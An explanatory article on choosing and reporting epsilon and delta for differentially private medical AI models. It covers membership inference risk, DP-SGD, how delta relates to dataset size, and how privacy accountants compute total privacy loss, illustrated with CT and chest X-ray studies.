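# Choosing and reporting epsilon and delta for differentially private medical models

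## What do epsilon and delta promise a patient?

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical standard for computing on personal data. It requires a procedure, such as training a model, to produce nearly the same results whether or not any one person's data is included. Two numbers, epsilon (ε) and delta (δ), set how close the results must be. Computer scientists introduced DP in 2006, and the US Census Bureau used it to protect the published results of the 2020 census. In medicine, the typical use is for a diagnostic model that a hospital has trained on its patients' records and wants to share with others.

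In *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024) trained models to detect pancreatic cancer on abdominal CT scans from a Munich hospital. The dataset had one scan from each of 1,625 patients, 867 with the cancer and 758 without. Suppose the hospital publishes such a model, and one of the scans came from a woman who has told neither her employer nor her insurer that she was examined. The published file contains a few million numerical parameters and no images. What could a stranger learn about her from it?

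### What a released model can leak

The most basic leak is that her scan was in the training data. A membership inference attack tries to establish this by exploiting the tendency of trained models to be slightly more confident about records they trained on than about new ones. The attacker enters the woman's record and compares the model's confidence with that of reference models, which are similar models the attacker has trained or downloaded. If the score looks more typical of a model that trained on the record than of one that did not, the attacker guesses "member". *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which the attacker needs only the predictions that any ordinary user would get.

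Membership in a model's training data may reveal nothing of interest if the model was trained on the general population, but it can reveal a diagnosis if the data came from patients with a particular disease. More than half the patients in the Munich set had pancreatic cancer, so an outsider who learns only that the woman was one of them can put her chance of having had it at about 53%. Knolle and colleagues point to a published model that predicts from routine blood tests how well a cancer immunotherapy will work. Everyone in its training data had cancer, so membership reveals that diagnosis. Published statistics can also reveal membership. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, recount how researchers used to publish the frequencies of gene variants among patients with a given disease because they assumed averages were safe. It turned out that someone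 who had a person's genome could in theory work out whether that person was in the patient group. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust then closed public access to the frequencies.

The attacker needs the woman's record to begin with. This limits the added risk somewhat for the pancreatic scans, because anybody who has her CT scan can ask a radiologist to read it. It limits the risk much less for the immunotherapy model, because a routine blood test does not reveal a cancer diagnosis. Attackers can also succeed with only part of a record. Knolle and colleagues repeated their attack on an emergency-department model using only basic facts such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs, and on an electrocardiogram model using one of the twelve leads. Success generally fell, but it stayed high for some patients.

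How well such attacks work depends heavily on whose record is the target. The same team took seven clinical datasets, trained 200 models on random subsets of the patients in each, and measured how reliably a model's confidence on each record revealed whether it had trained on that record. On their scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Averaged over all records, the attack did little better than guessing, but it was close to perfect for a small group of patients. With a large pre-trained network and a skin-image dataset, about one patient in ten scored 0.95 or above. These laboratory measurements used far more models than a casual attacker would train. In a more realistic trial against two public chest X-ray models, with a single downloaded reference model, the overall scores were 0.61 and 0.65. Even so, the woman in Munich could learn very little about her own risk from a low average,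 particularly if her scan is unusual.

### The definition

A useful guarantee therefore has to hold for every patient, including the one with the most unusual record, and against attackers whose methods and prior knowledge can't be fully predicted. An exact answer cannot provide this guarantee. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agency that publishes the number of 52-year-old women in its data. The count is 523 with Jessie's record and 522 with some other person's record in its place. How much a reader learns about Jessie from the exact count depends on what the reader already knows, and experts do not agree on how to model that. DP avoids the dispute by making the output random, so the procedure can return 522, 523 or another number whichever person's record is in the data. We can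 then compare how likely any given answer is in the two cases.

Formally, a randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Two datasets are neighbours if one contains a single record that the other lacks and they are otherwise identical. Here M is the whole training run. S can be any set of possible results, such as all the models that give the woman's scan a cancer score above 90%. The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped, so including her record can neither raise nor lower the probability of any outcome by much. The probabilities come from the random choices inside M, not from assumptions about the patients or the attacker, and the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows every other record.

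Epsilon sets the multiplicative limit, e^ε, which is about 2.7 at ε = 1, about 20 at ε = 3 and about 2,980 at ε = 8. Delta is a small extra allowance, which practitioners usually set near one over the number of records. If an outcome has a 1% probability without the woman's scan, then at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 its probability with her scan can be at most 2.719%, of which δ contributes only 0.001 percentage points. Delta matters more for outcomes that could never occur without her scan, because e^ε times zero is zero and δ is the entire allowance. The definition with δ = 0 is called pure DP.

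What a given ε means depends on two choices in the definition of "neighbouring" datasets. The first is how the datasets differ. The definition above adds or removes one record, but some authors swap one record for another. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, illustrate the difference with a sum of numbers between −1 and 1. Removing a number changes the sum by at most 1, while a swap can change it by 2, so a guarantee for swaps is roughly twice as strong at the same ε. The second choice is the unit of privacy, meaning what counts as one record. In the Munich set, protecting a scan is equivalent to protecting a patient. In the chest X-ray set that Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also used, 193,311 images came from 45,016 patients, and the stated guarantee covers single images.

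### What the guarantee leaves out

Dwork (2011) tells a parable about Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums go up after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. Her premiums would have gone up even if she had not been in the study. The finding caused this harm, and DP limits only the harm caused by participation. Kifer and colleagues make the same point with an American study of smoking and cancer that ended in 1972. Anyone can use its results to infer that a smoker born after that has a high risk of lung cancer. The inference may be unwelcome, but it cannot breach that smoker's privacy, since the study never had their data.

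ε is based on a comparison between two cases in which the hospital releases a model, one with the woman's scan in the training data and one without. It does not compare the situation before and after the release, because that test would count every useful medical discovery as a violation. Nissim, Steinke and colleagues (2018) state the promise in *Differential Privacy*, a primer for non-technical readers: anyone who sees the result will draw essentially the same inference about a person's private information whether or not the analysis included that information.

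If an insurer obtains a patient's scan by some other route and runs it through the hospital's model, the model may well flag a tumour. DP permits this because a model trained without her data would very probably have flagged it too, but a consent form could easily obscure this limit. DP also does not protect the scans on the hospital's own servers. Ponomareva and colleagues treat access control, consent and limits on data collection as separate duties, and see DP as most relevant to the finished model and its predictions, which the hospital deliberately exposes.

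The word "essentially" is also needed in that promise, because her scan would make no difference at all only if ε and δ were both 0. A procedure with that property would ignore everyone's scans and learn nothing.

### How training meets the definition

Most private medical models use DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) set out the version in general use. DP-SGD limits each example's influence during training. Abadi and colleagues rejected the alternative of adding noise once, to the finished parameters, because nobody has a tight bound on how far one example can move those parameters in a deep network, and noise large enough for the worst case would ruin the model.

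1. Sample a batch. Each example enters with a small probability q, independently of the others. For the chest X-rays, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used 128 divided by 153,502, or about 0.0008.
2. Compute a gradient for each example in the batch, that is, the direction and distance in which this one example would push the parameters. If a gradient is longer than a fixed limit C, shrink it to length C. With C = 1.5, as in the X-ray training, a gradient of length 6 shrinks to a quarter of its size and a gradient of length 1 stays as it is.
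3. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum, and divide by the expected batch size. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
4. Move the parameters a small distance against this noisy average.

After clipping, no scan, however unusual, can shift the sum by more than C, and the noise is proportional to C. Someone who sees the result of the step therefore cannot easily distinguish the effect of the woman's scan from random fluctuation.

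The order of operations in the third step matters when coding it from a paper. The equations in *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026), a review of 74 studies, add the noise after averaging but keep the same standard deviation, σC. Followed literally, they add more noise than the original algorithm by a factor of the batch size.

A single step reveals very little, but training takes many. The X-ray model went through its training data 150 times, or about 180,000 steps at that sampling rate. A privacy accountant, which is software or a formula, totals the privacy loss over all the steps and returns one ε for the chosen δ. Teams often run the calculation in reverse. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues chose ε and the number of steps, then solved for the noise multiplier that would reach that ε at the last step.

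### Epsilon as odds

Most patients and doctors don't know what an ε of 3 means. *What Are the Chances?* (2023), a paper on explaining ε, cites research in which non-experts struggled to understand what differential privacy guarantees. It also warns of "privacy theater", where people believe they have more protection than they do. Probabilities are easier to understand, and the definition of differential privacy can be converted into them in one line.

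Suppose δ = 0 and an observer has some prior belief that the woman's scan was in the training data. By Bayes' rule, the observer's odds after seeing the model equal the odds before, multiplied by the probability of getting that model with her scan divided by the probability of getting it without. The definition of differential privacy caps this ratio at e^ε, so the observer's odds that her scan was included can rise at most e^ε-fold.

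A prior of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. At ε = 1, these odds can rise to at most 2.72 to 9, a probability of 23%. The table gives the maximums for other cases.

| Observer's belief before seeing the model | Ceiling at ε = 0.5 | Ceiling at ε = 1 | Ceiling at ε = 3 | Ceiling at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 17% | 97% |
| 10% | 15% | 23% | 69% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 62% | 73% | 95% | 99.97% |

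The limit works downwards too: at ε = 1, the observer who started from 10% cannot drop below about 4%.

For the Munich cohort, we can extend the calculation from membership to diagnosis. Suppose a neighbour gives the woman a 10% chance of being in the training data, the neighbour learns only about membership, and her chance of pancreatic cancer outside the cohort is negligible. The neighbour would initially put her chance of cancer at about 5%. After the release, that estimate could rise to at most 12% at ε = 1, 37% at ε = 3 and 53% at ε = 8. The neighbour would also arrive at 53% after seeing her name on a leaked list of participants.

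The same factor applies to any event that follows from the release. If an insurer using the published model would have a 1% chance of turning the woman down when her scan is left out of the training data, including the scan can raise that chance to at most 2.7% at ε = 1. At ε = 8, the limit is 99.97%.

All these figures are ceilings that follow from ε alone. They describe the most revealing output that any procedure with that ε could produce, not what an attacker will achieve against a particular model. Bounds that account for the actual noise in DP-SGD are lower. Knolle and colleagues trained models at several levels of ε and found that attack success against individual patients fell as ε did. But the large ceilings show that ε = 8 alone rules out almost nothing, so any reassurance has to come from something other than ε.

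### Using the model and retraining it

Once the hospital has released a DP-trained model, nothing anyone does with it can weaken the guarantee, provided they do not go back to the training data. This property is called post-processing. A user may query the model a million times, copy its parameters, combine its answers with a stolen database or try an attack that nobody has yet invented, and the original ε and δ still hold. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that, for hospitals, this means queries to a finished model use up no more privacy budget.

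They contrast this with systems that keep the raw data and add fresh noise to each answer. Each query to such a system uses some of the privacy budget, so the operator has to track the total and stop answering when the budget runs out.

Retraining on a patient's data weakens that patient's privacy guarantee. Suppose a hospital releases a model at ε = 3 and a year later trains an improved one, again at ε = 3, on the same patients plus some new ones. By the simplest rule of composition, the epsilons add up, and so do the deltas. A patient whose scan went into both models has a guarantee of ε = 6, and an observer who began at 10% could now reach 98%, compared with 69% after the first release alone. A patient who joined in the second year still has ε = 3, so the figure reported with the new model is correct only for these newer patients.

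## Why is delta set near 1/N, and is that small enough?

The odds calculations above took δ to be zero, but a nonzero δ matters because the definition allows a procedure to publish a patient's record with probability δ.

### Publishing records at random

Suppose a hospital goes through its N patients' records and independently posts each full record on a public website with probability δ. This procedure satisfies (0, δ)-DP, so a reader who looked only at ε would think it perfectly private. With probability 1 − δ, the hospital does not post a given patient's record, and the website then looks exactly as it would if she had never been a patient. Including her can therefore change the probability of any outcome by at most δ, which is all the definition requires when ε = 0.

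The website exposes Nδ patients on average. At δ = 1/N, that is one patient per run, and the probability of exposing at least one is 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 63% for large N. This is why 1/N is treated as a ceiling. At or above it, a procedure can satisfy the definition and still be expected to publish a patient's record.

Other mechanisms with the same δ distribute the leaks differently. Canonne's *What is δ, and what δifference does it make?* (2021) describes a procedure that publishes a random fraction δ of the records, which is exactly one record when δ = 1/N. Damien Desfontaines's *Almost differential privacy* describes an algorithm that returns the number 42 with probability 1 − δ and the whole database otherwise. All of these designs expose Nδ people on average, but the chance that anyone is exposed varies. At δ = 1/N, it is 1/N for Desfontaines's algorithm, 63% when records leak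 independently, and 100% for Canonne's procedure.

*The Complexity of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan, 2017) shows that no value of δ gives both privacy and useful results when ε = 0. Suppose δ is at most 1/(2N) and the patients' records are replaced with blanks, one at a time. Each replacement shifts the probability of any outcome by at most δ, so all N together shift it by at most a half. The output on real patients then overlaps too heavily with the output on blanks to be useful. If δ is 1/(2N) or more, the definition allows a procedure that tosses a coin and, on heads, publishes a random patient's row. A private model therefore needs ε above 0 to learn anything useful from patients, and δ is tolerable only as a small addition.

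### How far below the ceiling?

Dwork and Roth call values of δ around 1/N very dangerous because they permit techniques that compromise the privacy of a few participants. They use the label "just a few" for the view that such techniques are good enough. They do not dismiss this view outright, since it is a social judgement about harms and benefits, but they point out that the unusual people may be the ones who most need privacy. Differential privacy is for those who reject "just a few".

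Ponomareva and colleagues advise setting δ far below 1/n, where n is the number of records. They reason from a worst case in which each record has a unique output that appears with probability δ if the record is in the data and never otherwise. An attacker who sees that output can be certain that the record was in the data. The expected number of records identified this way is δn, which they aim to keep well under 1.

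Sources differ on how far below 1/N δ should be. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) describes values "often much smaller" than 1/N as normal practice. Some rules set δ to 1/N^c for some c above 1, and OpenDP's *Randomized Response Surveys*, a guide from an open-source privacy software project, uses c = 2 as its rule of thumb. For a dataset of 975 scans, that gives a δ of about one in a million and an expected 0.001 exposures. If c is barely above 1, the reduction is much smaller. At c = 1.1, the same dataset still has an expected 0.5 exposures. Vadhan insists on a "cryptographically negligible" δ, one that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/N as the dataset grows. This standard is useful for proving theorems, but it only describes how δ shrinks as N grows, so it does not give a hospital with one dataset a specific value to use.

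Published medical values of δ can be much closer to 1/N. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained their pancreatic cancer model on 975 CT scans with δ = 0.001, and their chest X-ray model on 153,502 radiographs with δ = 0.000006. Nδ is therefore 0.98 for the scans and 0.92 for the radiographs. If a procedure published each record independently with probability δ, the chance of exposing at least one record would be about 62% for the scans and 60% for the radiographs.

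The two studies look alike on this measure, but the worst-case probability of exposure is 1 in 1,000 for one CT scan and about 1 in 167,000 for one radiograph. Setting δ near 1/N keeps the expected total number of exposures constant, so each person's risk grows as the dataset shrinks. This is awkward in medicine, where the small datasets are often the ones about a single serious disease. Desfontaines defends a tiny δ by comparing it with risks that people already ignore, such as the lifetime chance of being struck by lightning, which is roughly 1 in 10,000. The radiograph value is well below that risk, but the CT value is about ten times higher than it.

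### What should N count?

N has to be the number of units that the guarantee protects. Ponomareva and colleagues count records, while Desfontaines counts people because his neighbouring databases differ by one person. The two counts agree for the Munich scans, but N has to exclude patients whose data was not used in training, so it is 975, not the full cohort of 1,625.

The chest X-ray guarantee covers single images, so N should be the number of images. The set holds about 4.3 images per patient. A team that used the number of patients instead, because it wants to protect patients, would set δ at about 0.000022 and allow an expected 4.3 exposures across all the images. Even with the correct N, δ describes the risk to an image, not to a patient. Under the publish-at-random procedure, a patient with 20 radiographs has 20 chances of exposure, so her risk is close to 20δ. For DP-SGD, the general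 conversion from images to patients gives an even larger δ, because the δ for a group of images also grows with ε.

If a team trains with a patient-level guarantee from the start, N is the number of patients and the problem goes away.

### Gaussian noise fails differently

The definition allows catastrophic failures such as publishing records at random, but Canonne, who gives that example, says they cannot really happen with the algorithms people use. Ponomareva and colleagues likewise distinguish a "catastrophic" failure, which exposes part or all of the dataset, from a "graceful" one, where the promised ε does not quite hold but a looser bound does. They classify failures of the Gaussian noise in DP-SGD as graceful.

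Canonne's reassurance is a little too broad. Desfontaines gives a realistic counterexample, a survey that asks for people's favourite colour and lets them type anything. If one person types "ultramarine" and the published table has a row for it, everyone knows that at least one person gave that answer, however much noise the count contains. The usual remedy is to add noise to every count and then drop the rows that fall below a threshold. With a threshold of 5 and noise suited to ε = 1.1, a colour that only one person named still appears in the table 0.6% of the time. Its appearance fully discloses that someone named it, so here δ = 0.006 is the probability of a total failure. A hospital publishing counts of diagnoses as doctors typed them would have the same problem with a rare disease. Raising the threshold to 15 reduces δ to about one in ten million but removes more rare rows.

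To see why Gaussian noise behaves better, we need to measure how revealing each single output is. For an output o, the privacy loss is

L(o) = ln( Pr[M(D) = o] / Pr[M(D′) = o] ),

where D contains the woman's record and D′ does not. (For continuous outputs, densities replace the probabilities.) A loss of 0 means that the output was equally likely either way. A loss of ln 3, or about 1.1, means that it was three times likelier with her record, so an observer's odds that she was included triple. Because o is random, L is random too, and researchers call it the privacy loss random variable. Pure ε-DP means that L never exceeds ε. In the publish-at-random procedure, L is infinite whenever the woman's record appears, and that happens with probability δ.

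Desfontaines works through a Gaussian example in *The privacy loss random variable*. A database contains 1,000 blue-eyed people, an attacker is trying to decide whether the number is 1,000 or 1,001, and the publisher adds Gaussian noise with variance 3 to the count. At ε = ln 3, the privacy loss exceeds ε in about 5.4% of runs. The smallest δ that satisfies the definition is 0.011, so using that 5.4% as δ is valid but gives a larger value than necessary.

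The gap arises because δ weights each output by how far its loss exceeds ε. An output with a loss barely above ε adds almost nothing to δ, while one with an infinite loss adds its full probability. Most of the 5.4% comes from outputs with losses only slightly above ε.

### "The probability that privacy fails"

This makes it misleading to read δ as the probability that the ε guarantee fails. Someone who reads δ = 0.011 as a 1.1% chance of failure will think that losses above ε are five times rarer than they are, and that each one is a disaster. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* traces this reading to a stricter definition, probabilistic differential privacy, which does require the loss to exceed ε with probability at most δ. Canonne notes in a footnote that a procedure that meets the stricter definition also satisfies (ε, δ)-DP, but the converse is false.

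Vadhan gives an exact version of the gloss. A procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if and only if, for any two neighbouring datasets, we can set aside at most δ of the probability from each output distribution so that the remainders satisfy pure ε-DP. We can set aside only part of an output's probability. In the eye-colour example, we set aside a small fraction of the probability of each output just over the limit and nearly all the probability of the most revealing ones, for a total of 1.1%.

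That is hard to explain on a consent form. Kifer and colleagues want policymakers to have a minimally technical explanation of every privacy parameter, and they single out δ as lacking one. Experts describe the worst case instead. One expert interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025), a study on designing a privacy label, said that delta captures in the worst case "how much your data could be exposed in the clear". This is a fair description of what the definition permits, but it is much too pessimistic as a forecast for a model trained with DP-SGD.

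### One mechanism, many pairs

For Gaussian noise we can calculate the smallest δ for every ε. Take a single release of a number that one patient's record can change by at most 1, with noise of standard deviation σ. In the worst case, the output centres on 0 without her record and on 1 with it. The privacy loss at output x is then (2x − 1)/(2σ²), which exceeds ε when x is greater than εσ² + 1/2. If we use that range of outputs as the set S in the definition, we get

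δ(ε) = Φ(1/(2σ) − εσ) − e^ε · Φ(−1/(2σ) − εσ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The first term is the chance, with her record included, that the loss exceeds ε. The second is e^ε times the chance of the same outputs without her record. For the eye-colour example the first term is the 5.4%, and subtracting the second leaves 1.1%. Lecture notes from McMaster University credit the exact condition to Balle and Wang (2018).

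S has to be a range of outputs because checking one output at a time can miss a privacy failure. Vadhan imagines a procedure that publishes the whole dataset together with a random number between 1 and 1/δ. Each output then has a probability of at most δ, so each would pass the check.

The curve δ(ε) is the mechanism's privacy profile. The same mechanism satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy at every point on the curve. The table gives five points for σ = 1.

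| δ | Where such a value might come from | ε | Limit on the odds, e^ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | just under 1/N for 975 scans | 3.1 | 23 |
| 10⁻⁵ | common default | 4.4 | 80 |
| 6 × 10⁻⁶ | just under 1/N for 153,502 radiographs | 4.5 | 90 |
| 10⁻⁶ | about 1/N² for 975 scans | 4.9 | 130 |
| 10⁻⁹ | a much stricter choice | 6.2 | 480 |

Every row has the same noise and the same protection. But a team that set δ near 1/N would report ε = 3.1 with 975 scans and ε = 4.5 with 153,502 radiographs, so the smaller study would look more private only because it had fewer scans.

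Two guarantees with the same ε can also differ in δ, so an ε reported without its δ cannot be compared with another. Suppose two hospitals each report ε = 4.4 for a release of this kind, one at δ = 10⁻³ and the other at δ = 10⁻⁹. By the same formula, the first used a σ of about 0.76 and the second about 1.36, which is nearly 80% more noise. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses a similar pair as an example of guarantees that have equal ε but cannot be directly compared.

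The profile also shows how quickly larger losses become rare. At σ = 1, the loss exceeds 4.4 in about 5 runs out of 100,000, 5 in about 3 runs out of a million, and 8 in about 3 runs out of 100 trillion. In the publish-at-random procedure with δ = 10⁻⁵, the loss for a given patient is infinite in 1 run out of 100,000. Both satisfy the definition at ε = 4.4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, so a reader cannot tell from those two values alone which one a hospital has run. This is a good reason to name the mechanism alongside them.

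Gaussian noise can't achieve δ = 0 at any finite ε, because some outputs far out in the tail always reveal more than ε allows. As δ shrinks toward 0, ε therefore grows without limit. DP-SGD also takes many noisy steps on random batches, so its total privacy profile doesn't follow this one-line formula, and a team needs a privacy accountant to compute it.

### How 10⁻⁵ became a habit

Abadi and colleagues wrote in 2016 that δ is "preferably smaller" than 1/N, where N is the size of the dataset. In their experiments they used 10⁻⁵ for both MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour photographs for training. They gave no reason for the value where they introduced it, but they probably chose it because it is the largest power of ten below both 1/60,000 and 1/50,000. It makes Nδ 0.6 for MNIST and 0.5 for CIFAR-10, which is below the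 limit of 1 but not far below it.

We can also only infer how 10⁻⁵ spread. Researchers who develop a new private training method usually want to compare it with earlier ones on the same benchmarks, and ε values are comparable only at the same δ, so each paper that used 10⁻⁵ gave later ones a reason to use it too. OpenDP now gives "around 10⁻⁵ or smaller" as typical, alongside its rule that δ should be at most 1/n². A δ of exactly 10⁻⁵ meets that rule only for datasets of up to 316 records.

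The default δ can be too strict or too loose for medical data if researchers copy it without regard to N. For 975 CT scans, it would give an expected 0.01 exposures in the worst case, a hundredth of the number under the published δ. For 153,502 radiographs, it would give 1.5, which is over the ceiling. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues evidently did not copy it. Their two values look like 1/N rounded down to one digit, since 1/975 is 0.00103 and 1/153,502 is 0.0000065. Researchers also have an incentive to choose a δ just under 1/N, because the largest defensible δ gives the smallest ε to report, though this may not have influenced anyone.

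A stricter δ requires only moderately more noise. In the bound that Abadi and colleagues proved for DP-SGD, the noise needed for a given ε grows with the square root of ln(1/δ). Going from 1/N to 1/N² doubles the logarithm, which requires about 41% more noise. On MNIST, they found that changing ε at a fixed δ could affect accuracy a great deal, while changing δ between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁵ at a fixed ε made less difference. Extra noise may reduce accuracy more on a small hospital dataset than on MNIST's 60,000 handwritten digits, so a medical team would need to test this on its own data.

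Choosing a smaller δ for an existing model raises the reported ε but doesn't change the model, its accuracy or the patients' protection. The team can rerun the privacy accountant with δ set to 1/N² instead of 1/N and report both (ε, δ) pairs.

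## What does a privacy accountant calculate?

A privacy accountant takes a description of a training run and returns the total ε for a chosen δ. It needs neither the patients' data nor the finished model. For DP-SGD, the answer depends on six settings:

- **Noise multiplier (σ).** More noise gives a smaller ε.
- **Sampling rate (q).** A higher rate gives a larger ε.
- **Number of steps (T).** Opacus' *RDPAccountant*, part of an open-source library for private training, records σ and q at every step, so a team can change them during training.
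- **Delta (δ).** The user supplies it only when asking for ε.
- **Sampling scheme.** Each example may enter a batch independently (Poisson sampling), or the software may draw batches of a fixed size without replacement. Flower's *Source code for flwr.supercore.privacy_accounting*, from a framework for training across institutions, also has an option that gives no credit for sampling.
- **Neighbouring relation.** The user chooses between add-or-remove and swap.

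The clipping limit C is not on this list because the noise is proportional to it, so its value cancels out. The number of parameters and the learning rate don't affect the result either, and the size of the dataset affects it only through q and the choice of δ. The result is correct only if the training code samples and adds noise as these settings describe.

An accountant can calculate the running total of privacy loss at any point in training. Abadi and colleagues still fixed the number of steps and the privacy parameters in advance, because ordinary composition rules may fail when a team chooses those parameters based on earlier results.

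### Adding up the steps

An example shows why the method of adding matters. Suppose a hospital publishes the same statistic 10,000 times, each time with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation 100, and one patient's record can change the statistic by at most 1. Averaging the 10,000 answers reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 100/√10,000, or 1. The average contains everything the answers reveal about the patient, so the whole series has the same privacy profile as one release with σ = 1. At δ = 10⁻⁵, its true ε is 4.4.

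Linear composition, which adds up the epsilons and the deltas, gives a very different total of ε ≈ 490. To keep the total δ at 10⁻⁵, each of the 10,000 releases can have a δ of only 10⁻⁹, and at that δ each has an ε of about 0.049. This bound is valid but useless, because e^490 has more than 200 digits.

The bound is so large because it allows for every release being strong evidence for the same conclusion about whether the patient was included. In practice, some outputs make inclusion look more likely and others less likely, so much of the privacy loss cancels out.

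Advanced composition takes account of this cancellation. Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz (2021), in *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy*, give the rule as follows: k steps that each satisfy (ε, δ)-DP together satisfy (ε′, kδ + δ′)-DP, where

ε′ = ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

The first term grows with the square root of the number of steps. The second grows in proportion to the number of steps, but it is small when each step's ε is tiny. If half of the total δ goes to the individual releases and half to δ′, each term is about 25 in the hospital example. The total is about 50, which is a tenth of the linear figure but still more than ten times the true value. The rule uses only each step's ε and δ, so its bound must hold for every procedure with those values, including ones that leak much more than Gaussian noise.

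### Why random batches help

In DP-SGD, a patient's scan is absent from most batches, and this strengthens her privacy. Suppose that some result of a step has probability p when her scan is not in the batch and at most e^ε · p when it is (taking δ = 0 for simplicity). Her scan enters with probability q, so the overall probability of the result is at most

(1 − q)p + q·e^ε·p = [1 + q(e^ε − 1)]p.

The same limit holds in the other direction, so the ε of the step falls to ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)). With q = 0.01, an ε of 1 falls to 0.017, nearly 60 times smaller, but an ε of 8 falls only to 3.4. Sampling therefore helps most when the step adds plenty of noise. A nonzero δ shrinks to qδ. The benefit also depends on keeping each batch's membership secret. If an observer knows that a patient's scan was in a batch, the patient's guarantee for that step is only the original ε.

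Abadi and colleagues proved that, within a certain range of ε, increasing the noise in proportion to q√T is enough to keep ε fixed over a whole run, where q is the probability of sampling each record at a step and T is the number of steps. At a fixed noise level, ε is roughly proportional to q√T, so four times as many epochs (passes through the data) give about twice the ε. The chest X-ray model of Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues took about 180,000 steps, but its q was so small that q√T was only 0.35. A run of 10,000 steps with q = 0.01 has a q√T of 1, so it would have a larger ε at the same noise level.

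### The moments accountant and Rényi DP

Abadi and colleagues also devised a much better way to add up the steps, the moments accountant. It does not reduce each step to one (ε, δ) pair. It uses the privacy loss L of each possible output and calculates

α(λ) = ln E[e^(λL)]

for a range of positive numbers λ. The larger λ is, the more weight α(λ) gives to rare, very revealing outputs. The calculation has three stages:

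1. For each step, compute α(λ) from σ and q. Abadi and colleagues found that values of λ up to 32 were enough for their settings.
2. For each λ, add up α(λ) over all the steps. The sum is a valid bound even though each training step depends on the results of the earlier ones.
3. For each λ, calculate (α(λ) + ln(1/δ))/λ, using the total from the second stage, and report the smallest result as ε.

For the hospital's 10,000 releases, the total is α(λ) = λ(λ + 1)/2. This gives the smallest ε, 5.3, when λ is about 4.8. The accountant's result is much closer to the true ε than advanced composition's because the accountant uses the actual distribution of the Gaussian noise.

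The improvement for DP-SGD was similarly large in 2016. With q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, Abadi and colleagues calculated ε for 100 epochs as 9.34 by advanced composition (which they call strong composition) and 1.26 by the moments accountant. For 400 epochs, the values were 24.22 and 2.55. Only the method of calculation differed within each pair. Current accountants would give less than 1.26 for the first run.

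In 2017, Ilya Mironov turned the same idea into a privacy definition, Rényi differential privacy (RDP). It limits a measure of the distance between the two output distributions, called the Rényi divergence, at each order t above 1. The order t corresponds to λ + 1, and the limit ε(t) corresponds to α(λ)/λ. Limits at the same order add up from step to step. At the end, an RDP accountant can convert them to ordinary DP with the formula

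ε = ε(t) + ln(1/δ)/(t − 1),

and take the smallest value over all orders. This is the third stage of the moments accountant in different notation.

RDP accounting is fast, and Gopi and colleagues note that its running time does not depend on the number of steps. However, Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* that the final step, converting Rényi divergences to (ε, δ), always loses some precision. A sharper conversion formula reduces the hospital's ε from 5.3 to about 4.7, but the true value is 4.4.

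The software also needs a list of orders to try. DeepMind's *Source code for jax_privacy.accounting.accountants* (2025) has a default list of more than 100 orders between 1.01 and 512. Removing orders from the list can raise the reported ε but not lower it, because the accountant reports the smallest value it finds across the orders.

### Accountants that track the whole distribution

The newest accountants avoid this conversion by computing the distribution of the total privacy loss. *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* (2025) uses an accountant of this kind to compare different types of noise. The calculation works like this:

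1. Work out the distribution of the privacy loss for one step. For DP-SGD it depends only on q and σ.
2. Round the possible losses to an evenly spaced grid.
3. Combine the distributions of all the steps. The total loss is the sum of the losses at each step, so this is the same problem as finding the distribution of the total of many dice. A standard algorithm, the fast Fourier transform, does it quickly.
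4. For any ε, calculate δ as the average of 1 − e^(ε − L), counting outputs with a loss below ε as zero. Then search for the ε that gives the chosen δ.

The software is called either a PRV accountant, after the privacy loss random variable, or a PLD accountant, after the privacy loss distribution, which is the distribution of that variable. Both calculate the same quantity, but they round and control errors differently.

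Rounding is the main difficulty, because tiny errors can build up over thousands of steps. Gopi and colleagues shift the grid so that the rounded losses have the same average as the real ones. The errors then largely cancel, so a much coarser grid is enough. In their tests, an earlier program became unstable beyond 2,000 steps, while theirs handled longer runs. Their method returns a lower and an upper bound on ε, and a team should report the upper one.

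These accountants can be slow and can run into the limits of computer arithmetic. Gopi and colleagues' program accepts only δ above 10⁻¹⁰, and according to a comment in DeepMind's code, a grid spacing below 0.00001 can make the accounting both slower and less accurate. But these accountants give a team the whole privacy profile with very little error. Gomez and colleagues treat the results as practically exact because they nearly match what researchers have achieved in attacks where the attacker may choose the entire training set.

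The table compares the methods on the hospital's 10,000 releases at δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Method | What it uses from each release | Total ε |
|---|---|---|
| Linear composition | one (ε, δ) pair | about 490 |
| Advanced composition | one (ε, δ) pair | about 50 |
| Moments accountant | moments of the privacy loss | 5.3 |
| Rényi DP with a sharper conversion | moments of the privacy loss | 4.7 |
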